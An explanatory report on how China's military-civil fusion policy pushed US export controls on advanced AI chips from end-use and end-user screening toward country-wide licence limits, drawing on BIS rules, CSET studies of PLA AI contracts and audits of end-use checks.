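# Why China's military-civil fusion moved US chip controls from end-user rules to country-wide limits

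## What are military-civil fusion, end-user rules and country-wide limits?

Military-civil fusion is China's state policy of sharing technology, people and production between its civilian economy and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). American officials have cited it since about 2018 as a reason to keep advanced computer chips out of China. Until October 2022, the United States did this mainly by blocking sales for military uses and sales to named buyers. Other Chinese companies could still buy the best American AI chips (processors suited to training or running AI models, usually graphics processors, or GPUs). Since then, the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China.

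Suppose a Chinese AI company orders 2,000 GPUs from an American manufacturer. The company earns most of its income from hospitals, which use its software to read scans. It also has a contract with the army for software that identifies vehicles in drone footage, and both products run in the same data centre. The company lists hospital work as the purpose on its order form, which may well be true at the time. Whether the manufacturer can legally export the chips depends on whether US law restricts exports by product, use or buyer.

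The company is invented but realistic. iFlytek, a leading Chinese maker of voice recognition and translation software, also helps the police identify people by their voices. Allen (2023), in *China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, told a US congressional commission that such work gives companies like iFlytek experience and connections with the Chinese military as well as the police.

### Product, use and buyer

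The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its basic tool is the licence, which permits a particular export. A licence requirement is not in itself a ban, because the seller can apply and BIS reviews the application under a policy announced beforehand. The application is close to a formality if the policy is a presumption of approval, but under a presumption of denial BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. A short-lived global rule of January 2025 set a presumption of approval for vetted data centres in most of the world and a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

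What makes a licence necessary in the first place? Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, sort the American rules by what triggers them. List-based rules restrict a product. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List in which each entry has a classification number and a technical description, and for a chip that description is largely a matter of measured performance. End-use rules require a licence because of the product's intended use, even where the product is otherwise free of controls; the oldest examples cover almost anything that might help to build weapons of mass destruction. End-user rules require a licence because of who the user is. (Allen and Goldston add a fourth type, on services such as an American engineer's work for a Chinese chip factory.)

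Under an end-use rule, the order for 2,000 GPUs can go ahead without a licence as long as the seller doesn't know of a military purpose. The seller has to look into warning signs, but the use stated on the form is hospital work, which really is most of the company's business. Six months later, the company could move its drone work onto the chips it already has.

An end-user rule restricts chip sales according to who the buyer is. If BIS has listed a company, or if the company fits the rule's general definition of a military user, it needs a licence even for chips that would be used only for hospital scans. Other companies can get the chips without one. Some users are easy to classify. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) names the army, navy and air force, as well as police and government intelligence bodies.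 A software company with one army contract among a hundred hospital contracts is much harder to classify.

To apply a country-wide limit, the seller needs little more than the chip's data sheet and the delivery address. If the chips exceed the performance threshold and the address is in China, the order needs a licence, and nobody has to find out about the drones. A hospital ordering the same chips would need a licence too. Rules about use and users fail when the seller's information is wrong. A country-wide limit avoids that problem but restricts many buyers who have done nothing military, and this trade-off is at the centre of the dispute.

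In practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combines these types of rule. A country-wide limit is a list-based rule that BIS applies to one destination. The military end-use rule, section 744.21 of the export regulations, is described in BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. It applies only when certain listed goods are going to certain countries and the seller has "knowledge" of the military connection. When BIS weighs an application for a product on its control list, it considers the destination, the use and the user together. So the move from end-user rules to country-wide limits changed what triggers the requirement. BIS still considered who the buyer was, and it kept adding Chinese companies to its lists after 2022.

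The best known of those lists is the Entity List, which names companies, people, facilities and government institutions that BIS considers involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities against American security or foreign policy interests. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015 because of its supercomputers, and the telecoms company Huawei in 2019. A separate Military End User List covers a narrower range of goods. Buyer-by-buyer control can also make exports easier. Under the validated end-user programme, approved buyers can receive certain goods without individual licences, though an approval can become outdated. The Congressional Research Service notes that AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chip-making equipment, stayed in the programme until December 2024.

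These controls would have little effect if they covered only goods shipped from America, because factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make many of the chips that American companies design. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS applied it to Huawei, so that a foreign chip factory using American tools needed a licence to make chips for the company. BIS has widened the rule several times since. Allen and Goldston interpret the December 2024 version, which covers foreign chip-making equipment containing American chips, as treating effectively every chip in the world as American.

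### Fusion as Chinese leaders describe it

Chinese leaders wanted civilian industry to help the armed forces long before the policy was called military-civil fusion. The think tank CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) traces the idea to Deng Xiaoping in the early 1980s. It was then called *junmin jiehe*, usually translated as civil-military integration, and a chapter in *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA* says it slowly took root as a military modernisation strategy from the 1990s. Progress was poor, with state-owned arms makers keeping most of the PLA's business and the private companies producing China's most interesting technology largely uninvolved.

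In a 2007 report to the Communist Party's congress, Xi Jinping's predecessor, Hu Jintao, used the word *ronghe*, or fusion, which was stronger than the earlier term, integration. According to Audrey Fritz in CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, integration had centred on defence technology, while fusion meant coordinating the military and civilian economies much more broadly, for the benefit of both. Fritz counted four uses of the newer term in the five-year plan for 2011–15 and ten in the plan for 2016–20.

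Most accounts say Xi made fusion a national strategy in March 2015, when he called at the annual parliamentary session for China to implement it in depth, though American officials have sometimes said 2014. The 2015 defence white paper had a section on fusion, and the five-year plan that followed named the sea, space and cyberspace as priorities. On 22 January 2017, the party's Political Bureau set up a central commission, headed by Xi, for "decision-making, deliberation and coordination of major issues", according to Xinhua's official announcement, *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017). The English title is milder than the Chinese one. In *军民融合发展(jūnmín rónghé fāzhǎn)* (2017), the state newspaper China Daily prints the Chinese phrase beside its English translation, "integrated military and civilian development". Americans translate the same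 phrase as "military-civil fusion".

The stated aim of military-civil fusion was for China's national wealth and military strength to grow together. Research, infrastructure and skilled people were to serve both, and private companies were to find it easier to bid for defence work. CNAS reads the policy as a remedy for a weakness, since China would not have needed a commission under its top leader to bring its best engineers and its army together if they already worked together easily. In 2021, CNAS still judged the fusion to be mostly an aspiration.

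The term "military-civil fusion" has since almost vanished from official Chinese documents. *National Strategic Integration* (Cheung, 2023) reports that the authorities promoted fusion through trade fairs and published policies until foreign criticism mounted, and censored the term in 2019. Its successor, national strategic integration, is a broader plan to join civilian, military and security planning at the highest level. Five major Chinese outlets mentioned the new term fewer than 20 times a year on average from 2017 to 2021, but 127 times in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi raised it before military delegates in March.

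*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 essay in The Diplomat, argues that the policy continued after the term was dropped. The five-year plan of March 2026 doesn't mention fusion, but the party's charter still listed it after its 2022 revision, and provincial fusion offices were still at work in 2025. One naval research laboratory in Qingdao removed "military-civil fusion" from its name and kept operating. Cheung likewise found that the 2017 commission was overseeing the successor policy. The surviving offices are better evidence of whether the policy continues than the missing term is, though their survival is weak evidence of how much they achieve.

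### What American officials say is different

Armies everywhere buy from civilian companies. The American military paid for early work on the internet and GPS, and Amazon and Microsoft have competed hard for Pentagon cloud contracts. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese president takes on new role to spearhead civilian-military tech transfer*, Xu Qiliang, then one of China's most senior generals, called in 2015 for a military-industrial complex like the American one and said that many countries drew on civilian resources. Chinese scholars also use the phrase "military-civil fusion" for what the United States does.

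Ford (2020), writing as an assistant secretary of state, granted that most governments want innovation and that those with armed forces want them to have the best technology available. But he argued that fusion was "nothing like what normal countries do", because the Chinese state backed it with coercion and gave nobody within its reach a choice. The State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* also alleged theft and the diversion of foreign technology, and listed semiconductors and AI among the targets. Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went further and said that Chinese law requires companies to share their technology with the military.

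That last claim is weak, because CNAS found no statute that compels companies to take part. A draft law on fusion had made little progress by 2020, and the party charter only lists fusion among several strategies for party members to pursue. Other laws impose vague duties to assist national security. The state can pressure a company without any law, but companies do resist. When regulators wanted user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, it handed the data over on paper, which made it much harder to use. CNAS concluded that fusion worked more through incentives than through force.

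The dispute over whether Chinese companies are compelled to help the PLA matters less for export rules than it seems to. The argument for a country-wide limit requires only that some civilian buyers serve the PLA, for money or under pressure, and that American sellers cannot reliably tell which ones. Whether that justifies restricting all the other buyers is a separate question that a definition of fusion cannot settle.

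The main American steps came in this order:

- 2007: BIS begins to require licences for certain goods meant for military uses in China.
- 2020: BIS extends that rule to military users in China, even when they want the goods for civilian work.
- 2022: In October BIS requires a licence for the most powerful AI chips sold to any buyer in China.
- 2023: In October BIS extends the limit to chips that Nvidia had adjusted to fall just below it.
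- 2025: Washington restricts the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for China, then approves sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- 2026: Washington goes back to approving individual Chinese buyers.

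## How did the military end-use rule work before October 2022?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the military end-use rule, section 744.21, in June 2007, when its general policy was to approve exports to civilian buyers in China. Many products on the Commerce Control List could go there without a licence, and BIS wanted to keep some of them out of Chinese weapons. *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) at first applied the rule to about 20 kinds of product, including aircraft engines, lasers, underwater equipment and navigation systems. A seller needed a licence for these only if it knew that the buyer intended them, at least in part, for a military use in China.

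Military end use meant building a product into military equipment, or employing it in the "use", "development" or "production" of such equipment. The regulations defined "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Because the list was joined by "and" rather than "or", a seller could argue that a tool used only to repair fighter jets fell outside the definition. BIS reviewed licence applications case by case, and refused a licence if the goods would make a "material contribution" to China's military capabilities contrary to American security interests.

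The rule hardly covered chips. BIS first proposed to cover 47 entries on the control list, and exporters responded with more than 1,000 pages of comments. Many argued that the rule would achieve nothing because China could buy the same goods elsewhere or already made them. BIS reviewed the entries, weighing military value against foreign supply and the size of American sales, and kept 31 of them in whole or in part. The remaining electronics were fast digital oscilloscopes and flash X-ray equipment. The list also included computers above a certain speed, but not processors sold on their own. BIS expected the rule to lead to licence applications for about $5 million of goods a year.

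The same notice created the validated end-user programme, which was open to Chinese buyers with a record of purely civilian work. So in 2007 BIS assumed that military customers in China could be distinguished from civilian ones, and that American companies could do much of the sorting.

### What the seller had to know

Exporters that sold through distributors told BIS that they often had no accurate information about the final use of their products, especially once another company had built them into something else. They asked for a narrower test that counted only actual, positive knowledge of a military use. Some also asked BIS to publish the names of military buyers, which would have moved the work of identifying them from companies to the government.

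The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned down both requests. It replied that a list of users would not suit the rule, which depended on how a product would be used and "not necessarily by whom". It also kept the definition of knowledge from its other end-use rules, which includes having reason to know. Sellers were already supposed to screen their customers under those rules, and BIS saw no evidence that one more check would cost them much.

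The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) explain that a seller has knowledge of a fact if it is sure of the fact or aware of a "high probability" that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

Suppose three American companies each sell a covered product to the same Chinese buyer, which plans to pass it to a missile factory. The first company has an email that mentions the factory, so it knows where the product is going. The second has seen missile contracts on the buyer's website and decided not to ask about them, and BIS could well treat that as knowledge. The third asks sensible questions but gets plausible lies, so it has no knowledge and can ship without a licence, although the product ends up in the same factory. The test penalises carelessness and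 wilful blindness, but a buyer can defeat it by lying convincingly to a careful seller.

Even when a seller did not know of a military use, BIS could require a licence for a particular export by informing the company, privately or in a published notice, that the risk of military use was too high. This helped only where BIS had the information. A company that had heard nothing from BIS still had to make its own inquiries.

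### The changes of 2020

On 28 April 2020, BIS published two rules to address the mixing of civilian and military work, each in a different way. Both took effect on 29 June. In the first, BIS rewrote the military end-use rule.

| | From June 2007 | From June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in China | Military use | Military use or military user |
| Covered products | 31 control-list entries, in whole or in part | 17 more entries, including general electronic components |
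| Work on military equipment | "Use", defined as six activities joined by "and" | Any one of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing |
| Licence review | Case by case | Presumption of denial |

Adding military users was the biggest change for sellers. BIS had applied the rule to military users in Russia and Venezuela since 2014, but in China it had covered only military uses. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that sellers would now need to check Chinese customers more carefully, "particularly in view of China's widespread civil-military integration". The rule now covered China's armed forces, police and intelligence bodies, as well as anyone else in China whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military uses.

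BIS said there was no minimum amount of military work that made a company a military user. A company that developed, produced, maintained or used military items qualified, whatever it wanted the goods for. The hospital-scan company with one army contract arguably qualified from June 2020, since its software could be said to support the operation of a military drone.

The guidance was much less definite about organisations with several parts. If one department of a university did army research and another wanted equipment for civilian research, the Bureau of Industry and Security told sellers to take the army work "into account" along with everything else they knew about the buying department. It gave similar advice about parent companies and subsidiaries. For a military hospital, sellers were to consider the hospital's relationship to the armed forces and which patients it treated. WilmerHale's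 *New Commerce Department FAQs Require Due Diligence by Exporters* (2020) said such answers "effectively deputize companies" to find risky buyers.

With the second rule, *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abolished an exception that had let companies ship certain goods controlled for national security reasons to most civilian buyers in China and other countries of security concern without a licence. Sellers could no longer decide for themselves whether a buyer qualified. BIS accepted that many countries combine civilian and defence technology for efficiency and growth. But it argued that this made it harder for companies to know whether a buyer was military, and that some governments were pursuing strategies meant to obscure the answer. It also cited export data and enforcement cases in which supposedly civilian buyers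 had diverted American goods to military users, though it published no figures for either.

On the same day, BIS said that military buyers were getting harder to recognise and required companies to identify more of them. Its reasoning in the CIV notice supports the abolition of CIV better than the new military end-use rule. If sellers cannot tell which buyers are military, asking them for more diligence will help little, and it makes more sense for the government to review every sale. After June 2020, even a hospital needed a licence for goods that CIV had covered, unless another exception applied. In that respect the change anticipated the country-wide limits of 2022 on a small scale, although BIS still reviewed these applications case by case.

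According to a legal alert republished by JD Supra, nobody knew what an applicant would have to submit to overcome officials' concerns about military-civil fusion when the government reviewed a licence application. Abolishing the CIV licence exception also made little difference to AI chips, because GPUs were not then controlled and so had not needed it, according to research by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

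### Naming the military users

In December 2020 BIS published its first Military End-User List, after declining to publish such a list in 2007. It had 102 entries, 57 under China and 45 under Russia, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Military End User List* (2020). Exporters had kept asking for a list, and the earlier objection to one no longer applied to China because the rule now covered military users as well as military uses.

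According to Steptoe's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Military End User List*, a seller needed a licence for covered products if a listed company was the purchaser, the end user or a consignee. The seller no longer had to investigate whether that company did military work. But the National Law Review's *US Commerce Names “Military End Users”, Limits Access to Certain US Goods* reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recognised it could not know or list every military user. An unlisted company could still meet the general definition, so a seller that found no match on the list had to make its own inquiries. BIS's announcement also pointed exporters to a Defense Department list of Communist Chinese military companies as a source of warning signs.

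BIS wrote a stricter rule, section 744.22, which took effect on 16 March 2021 and applied to military intelligence services in China and several other countries. As BIS explained in the Federal Register (2021), the rule covered every product subject to American export law, while section 744.21 covered only the products on its own list. It also barred Americans from helping these users, for example by arranging finance or transport, even when the goods were outside American export law. Like section 744.21, it depended on the exporter knowing who the customer was or on BIS telling the exporter.

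### Two or three applications a year

BIS published one figure for how many licence applications it received under the military end-use rule, "approximately two to three annually", in its April 2020 Federal Register notice. It believed the number was so small because exporters were likely to be refused. By comparison, BIS estimated in the same notice 31,878 hours of work for the wider category of paperwork that includes licence applications, at 42.5 minutes a submission, which comes to about 45,000 submissions.

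The figure covers military uses in China together with military uses and users in Russia and Venezuela, so the Chinese share may have been one application a year or none. It also dates from before BIS added military users in China and the presumption of denial. BIS expected only a few more applications under the wider rule, since it would probably refuse those too.

The figure does show that officials were not using licences to sort acceptable sales from dangerous ones, because they saw too few cases. Companies did almost all the sorting themselves. A salesperson or compliance officer either dropped an order or decided that it needed no licence, and neither decision produced an application.

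The figure therefore doesn't show whether the rule worked. BIS would have received very few applications whether companies recognised nearly every military order and turned it down, or failed to recognise most military orders and shipped the goods. BIS's explanation supports the first possibility, which is plausible for obviously military buyers, since there is little point in applying for a licence to supply a missile factory. But BIS offered it as a belief and gave no count of abandoned orders. Deciding between the two possibilities would require evidence of what the Chinese military received.

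### One order for GPUs

Suppose a reseller in Shenzhen orders 100 data-centre GPUs, designed by an American company and made in Taiwan. They will ship directly from Taiwan to China. The reseller has no military business of its own and isn't on any American list of restricted buyers. It has already agreed to sell the GPUs to an army research institute, but it tells the American company that they are for cloud-computing customers.

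The military end-use rule applied only to products on its list. Before June 2020 a bare GPU was not listed, so the seller needed no licence under section 744.21 even if the army institute was the buyer. (A complete server might have counted as a fast computer, a category listed since 2007.) In June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 3A991, which covers electronic devices and components outside the stricter entry 3A001. On a plain reading, that includes an ordinary data-centre GPU. From then on the seller also had to check whether the use or user was military, because the rule required a licence only in those cases. BIS did not restrict powerful AI chips for every buyer in China until its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

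Section 744.21 would not have covered the GPUs in any case, because of where they were made. It applied only to products subject to American export law, and CSET concluded that it did not reach chips made abroad and shipped from outside the United States, even if Americans had designed them. Taiwan would not have stopped the GPUs either, because apart from some programmable chips, no other country specifically regulated semiconductor exports to China. The order therefore needed no licence, and section 744.21 would not have required one even if the army institute had ordered the GPUs in its own name.

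This gap was unrelated to military-civil fusion, since BIS left it open even for buyers known to be military. BIS could have tried to close it without restricting civilian buyers such as hospitals, by applying the foreign direct product rule to military users in China much as it had applied it to Huawei in 2020. The failure to stop such a sale is evidence that the old rule was badly drafted for an industry that makes its chips in Taiwan, not that screening buyers can't work.

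To see whether screening could have worked, suppose the GPUs first pass through a warehouse in California, which puts them under American export law. The seller now has to consider whether the buyer, a Shenzhen reseller, is a military end user. In its answers to exporters, BIS defined the end user as the person who receives the product and ultimately uses it, which excludes an intermediary. For example, BIS said that a distributor selling laptops and phones to both military and civilian customers is not a military end user because of its military sales. Nor is a company that assembles computer systems, merely because the military is among the customers for its general products. The reseller is therefore not a military end user, and the seller can send it the GPUs without a licence unless the seller knows that they are going to a military customer.

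Whether the American company needs a licence depends on what it knows. The reseller has said that the GPUs are for cloud computing. If the company checks the reseller's name against the lists, asks who the cloud customers are and gets a believable answer, it has no knowledge of the army institute and needs no licence. It would need one if the reseller had mentioned the institute, or if the company had noticed something suspicious and chosen not to follow it up. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, which examined Chinese military purchase records from 2020, found that the PLA bought American-designed chips through intermediaries, and that probably none of those purchases had needed a licence.

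Section 744.21 also covers transfers within China, so once the GPUs had come through California, the reseller needed a licence before it handed them to the army institute. Unlike the American company, the reseller knew who the customer was, but it had good reason not to apply. The sale was between two Chinese parties, with no American company involved, so to enforce the rule BIS would have had to learn about the sale some other way, for instance by visiting the reseller and asking to see the chips.

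## Why is it hard to tell which Chinese buyers serve the military?

The military end-use rule depended on what American sellers knew about their customers, and even careful sellers could learn much more about some customers than others. Army units and the big state arms makers are easy to recognise. A university with both civilian and weapons laboratories is harder to judge, as is a private company that sells to both hospitals and the army. Some civilian companies never deal with the army but make products that it later buys from somebody else.

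### Army units and state arms makers

Chinese army units often do business under a number instead of a name. In 2020, Unit 63871 ordered research connected with a drone for jamming microwave signals. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study of the PLA's AI purchases, traced the number to what is probably a munitions test base. A seller doesn't need to identify the unit, since the number alone shows that the buyer is military.

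China's state arms makers are large groups that also run civilian businesses. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), for example, makes both military radars and power-plant equipment, and has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a later CSET study, found that CETC won 90 of the PLA's published AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other state-owned company. A seller should stop at once if an order comes from CETC's 54th Research Institute, because the institute is on the Entity List. If the order comes from one of the commercial subsidiaries, the seller may first have to find out who owns that subsidiary.

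A buyer's absence from the Entity List is also weak evidence that it doesn't serve the military. The Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, another part of CETC, describes itself as China's first research institute for automated command systems and advertises products that help with military decisions. BIS added it to the list only in December 2022, so before then a seller would have had a better warning from the institute's own description than from the list. Hull (2023), a former acting head of BIS, told a congressional commission that BIS almost always listed companies for past conduct, although its rules also let it list those that pose a risk.

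### One campus, many laboratories

Seven Chinese universities have such close ties to the arms industry that they are known as the Seven Sons of National Defence: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees them. All seven won AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, for a total of 114. A seller who knows these names can tell that the buyer has military ties.

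Knowing that a university works for the army doesn't show which of its laboratories do. Harbin Engineering University won ten of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues collected. It lists 59 research institutes, including one for AI and one for polar technology that it runs with Russia, but neither of these two appears in the contracts.

Computers make the problem worse because laboratories can share them. Suppose a university's computing centre orders 200 GPUs for a machine that is open to every department. One group uses it to train a model that finds tumours on scans, while another trains a model to guide missiles. The purchasing office tells the American seller that the machine is for general research, which is true. The seller could ask for a list of users, but the missile group could start using the machine a year later without anyone moving the chips.

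BIS advises sellers to take a university's other military work "into account", but this doesn't settle whether to sell a machine that military and cancer researchers would share. In practice, the seller has to refuse the whole university, including the cancer researchers, or take the university's word about how the machine will be used.

Civilian universities also win military contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 in the same two years and Tsinghua University won seven. Shanghai Jiao Tong's work included tracking fast-moving targets and generating designs for underwater drones, according to a press report reposted in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

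A seller without time to investigate a buyer could consult the China Defence Universities Tracker, in which an Australian think tank rates universities by risk. McFaul and colleagues compared it with the 51 universities that had won at least two AI contracts. Of these, 29 were rated high or very high risk, 14 were rated medium or low, and eight were missing. East China Normal University, which was rated "low", won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which wasn't in the tracker, won a contract for a prototype that helps swarms of drones or other unmanned vehicles navigate together. However, the tracker dates from 2019, several years before these contracts.

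### Private companies that sell to both sides

CSET's two studies of the PLA's AI suppliers draw on contract notices that Chinese military buyers, including some state arms makers, published themselves.

| | CSET (2021) | McFaul and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 343 AI contracts, April–November 2020 | 2,857 AI contract notices, January 2023–December 2024 |
| Suppliers | 273 | 1,560, of which 338 won at least two contracts |
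| Private companies | 166 of the 273 (61%) | 243 of the 338 (72%) |
| New companies | 108 of the 166 founded since 2010 | Two-thirds of the 243 founded after 2010 |
| On American lists | 22 of the 273 (8%) | No exact share, but the "vast majority" of private companies and research institutions were not under US sanctions |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the two studies sorted contracts differently and the later one looked closely only at repeat winners. The 2025 study counted any company that didn't report state ownership as "private", and McFaul and colleagues think many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

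The 8% is a rough estimate of the share of suppliers that American export rules blocked by name. CSET counted three lists, but only one of them, the Entity List, restricts exports, so 8% may be too high. The other two are a Treasury list that restricts investment and a Defense Department list that mainly informs the public. But CSET left out BIS's Military End-User List, which might have added a few names. Either way, a seller who checked only the lists would have missed most of the suppliers.

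Most of the private suppliers in the 2021 study had fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital, the sum that a company's owners have promised to invest. Some had an obvious civilian business. Wego, for example, makes medical devices as well as equipment for diagnosing faults. In November 2020 it won a PLA contract for predictive maintenance, which uses software to predict when equipment will need repair. The company is quite similar to the invented hospital-scan company with one army contract.

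Other suppliers hide very little about their military work. PIESAT, a satellite-data company on the Shanghai stock exchange, markets combat simulations and software that recognises targets. McFaul and colleagues found that private suppliers often promote both civilian and military uses of their products on their websites. A seller who can read Chinese could therefore identify many of them by searching company websites and the PLA's contract notices. This would be easier than CSET's task of sorting through thousands of notices, because a seller has to check only one customer at a time.

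The search would still miss a lot. The notices leave out classified contracts, and a company that does well in a public tender can later win invitation-only contracts. Around 1,200 of the 1,560 suppliers in the 2025 study won just one contract in two years, and a search before that award might have found nothing about them.

Ownership can mislead a seller too. The private company with the most contracts was iFlytek Digital, which won 20. BIS had put iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019, and iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021. But McFaul and colleagues note that iFlytek executives were among those who ultimately benefited from the new ownership.

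American companies often pay specialists to investigate buyers' military connections in China, but the Chinese authorities have made that work riskier. In March 2023 they raided the office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained staff. Hull argued that if China obstructs such research, Washington should demand more proof before it allows sensitive exports.

### Civilian products that the army buys later

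Suppose a Chinese company makes drones for spraying crops and buys American GPUs to train their navigation software. It has never dealt with the army. A year later, an army unit buys 50 of the drones through a website and uses them to look for enemy vehicles. Nobody lied to the American chip seller, and there was no military link for it to discover when it shipped the GPUs.

CSET found that PLA units and state arms makers buy ready-made drones through a public purchasing site called the Drone Network. The site lists an underwater vehicle that the Japanese company Kawasaki equips with a robotic arm for inspecting pipelines and cables. CSET thought some PLA units might buy such vehicles to detect things under the sea.

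A seller can still make a reasonable guess from the type of product. Market researchers estimated that military and security services made up more than 40% of China's drone market, so a drone maker deserves more questions than a maker of accounting software. But a seller can't tell from that estimate whether a particular drone maker supplies the military. The crop-drone company was probably not a military end user under BIS's guidance on makers of general products, even after the army had bought its drones.

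### Checks on site

BIS can also send its own officers to visit a buyer, either before it grants a licence, to confirm that the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as agreed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how the visits after delivery work. Analysts use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments, an export control officer goes to the site, and BIS rates the result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means that the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the buyer wouldn't cooperate or couldn't be found.

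In China, BIS also needs the government's consent to carry out checks. Hull listed advance approval, long delays and other bureaucratic obstacles among the difficulties. A congressional review found that BIS couldn't carry out meaningful checks in China. The review called on the Commerce Department to renegotiate its agreement with Beijing on checks or restrict exports to China further, according to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a law firm's summary.

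When BIS can't complete a check, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which is much milder than the Entity List. Exporters can still sell to a listed buyer, but they can't use licence exceptions, and for goods that need no licence they must first get a written statement from the buyer. BIS added 33 Chinese organisations in February 2022 because it couldn't complete checks on them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List* reported.

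On 7 October 2022, BIS set deadlines for governments to allow checks on buyers in their countries. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that if a check hasn't taken place within 60 days of the request, BIS begins the process of adding the buyer to the Unverified List. If the host government holds up the check for another 60 days after the listing, BIS begins the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List, and officials from several departments decide whether to do so. A Chinese company that had done nothing wrong could thus go from no restrictions to the Entity List in a little over four months because its own government had failed to arrange a visit. The threat of listing gave Beijing a reason to let the officers in.

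BIS added 31 Chinese organisations, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, to the Unverified List on the same day, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022). The new policy seems to have had an effect quickly. Pan reported in *Tech war* that, by the next month, Chinese companies were contacting American officials to arrange checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 62 post-delivery checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022, 238 in fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the policy, and 174 in 2024.

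Those figures include some checks that BIS never finished, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) gives a lower count for about the first 15 months of the policy. Even that count suggests that China could have admitted many more officers before the policy than it did.

BIS still made very few visits. Over five years, it selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for a check, out of 9.3 million exports, though that total includes goods that nobody would need to check. BIS has few people for this work. Its enforcement arm had 247 positions in 2024, and it asked Congress for 18 export control officers in its 2026 budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

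BIS caused some of the problems itself. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 99 of the 642 checks still open in BIS's computer system. BIS had never carried out 23 of them. In the other 76 cases, it had mostly made the visit but hadn't processed the result on time, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS hadn't added buyers with unsatisfactory results to its internal watch list. The system had no reminders for overdue checks, and BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. More staff and better software could fix much of this without any change in China.

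A site visit would not by itself show who has used a shared computer. An officer who counts 200 GPUs in a university's computing centre can confirm that the university hasn't resold them. To find out whether a group working on missiles has used them, the officer would need the machine's records, and the university would have had time to prepare, since the Chinese government has to approve the visit in advance.

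### How far has fusion gone?

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argue in their 2021 CNAS study that fusion is patchy, that bureaucracy obstructs it and that people in Washington often overstate it, in part by treating Chinese plans as results. American officials have sometimes described fusion as if it already covered the whole economy. Hull, for instance, called China's military build-up a "whole-of-private sector effort".

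In CSET's newer figures, 11 of the 15 organisations with the most AI contracts in 2023 and 2024 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. Among organisations that won more than one contract, state-owned companies received about 63% of the money in contracts with a published value, and private companies about 26%. Private companies still face high barriers, and the state arms makers have little competition for major weapons. Sichuan Tengden's sale of its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA was one of the first known sales of a complete weapons system by a private company. But Tengden's founder came from a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments had invested in the company.

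The contracts with a published value also add up to only $535.5 million over the two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues don't claim that fusion policy brought in the new suppliers. China's civilian technology industry was growing fast anyway, and AI companies may have seen the military as just another customer.

These are good reasons to doubt the broadest American claims. They also strengthen the case for screening, because if a few dozen well-known organisations do most of the important work, BIS can list them. But the work is more spread out than the ranking suggests. The top 25 organisations won only 23% of the contracts, and private companies won more contracts than state-owned companies or research institutions. The figures are probably less reliable for the biggest projects, since the PLA doesn't publish its classified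 contracts.

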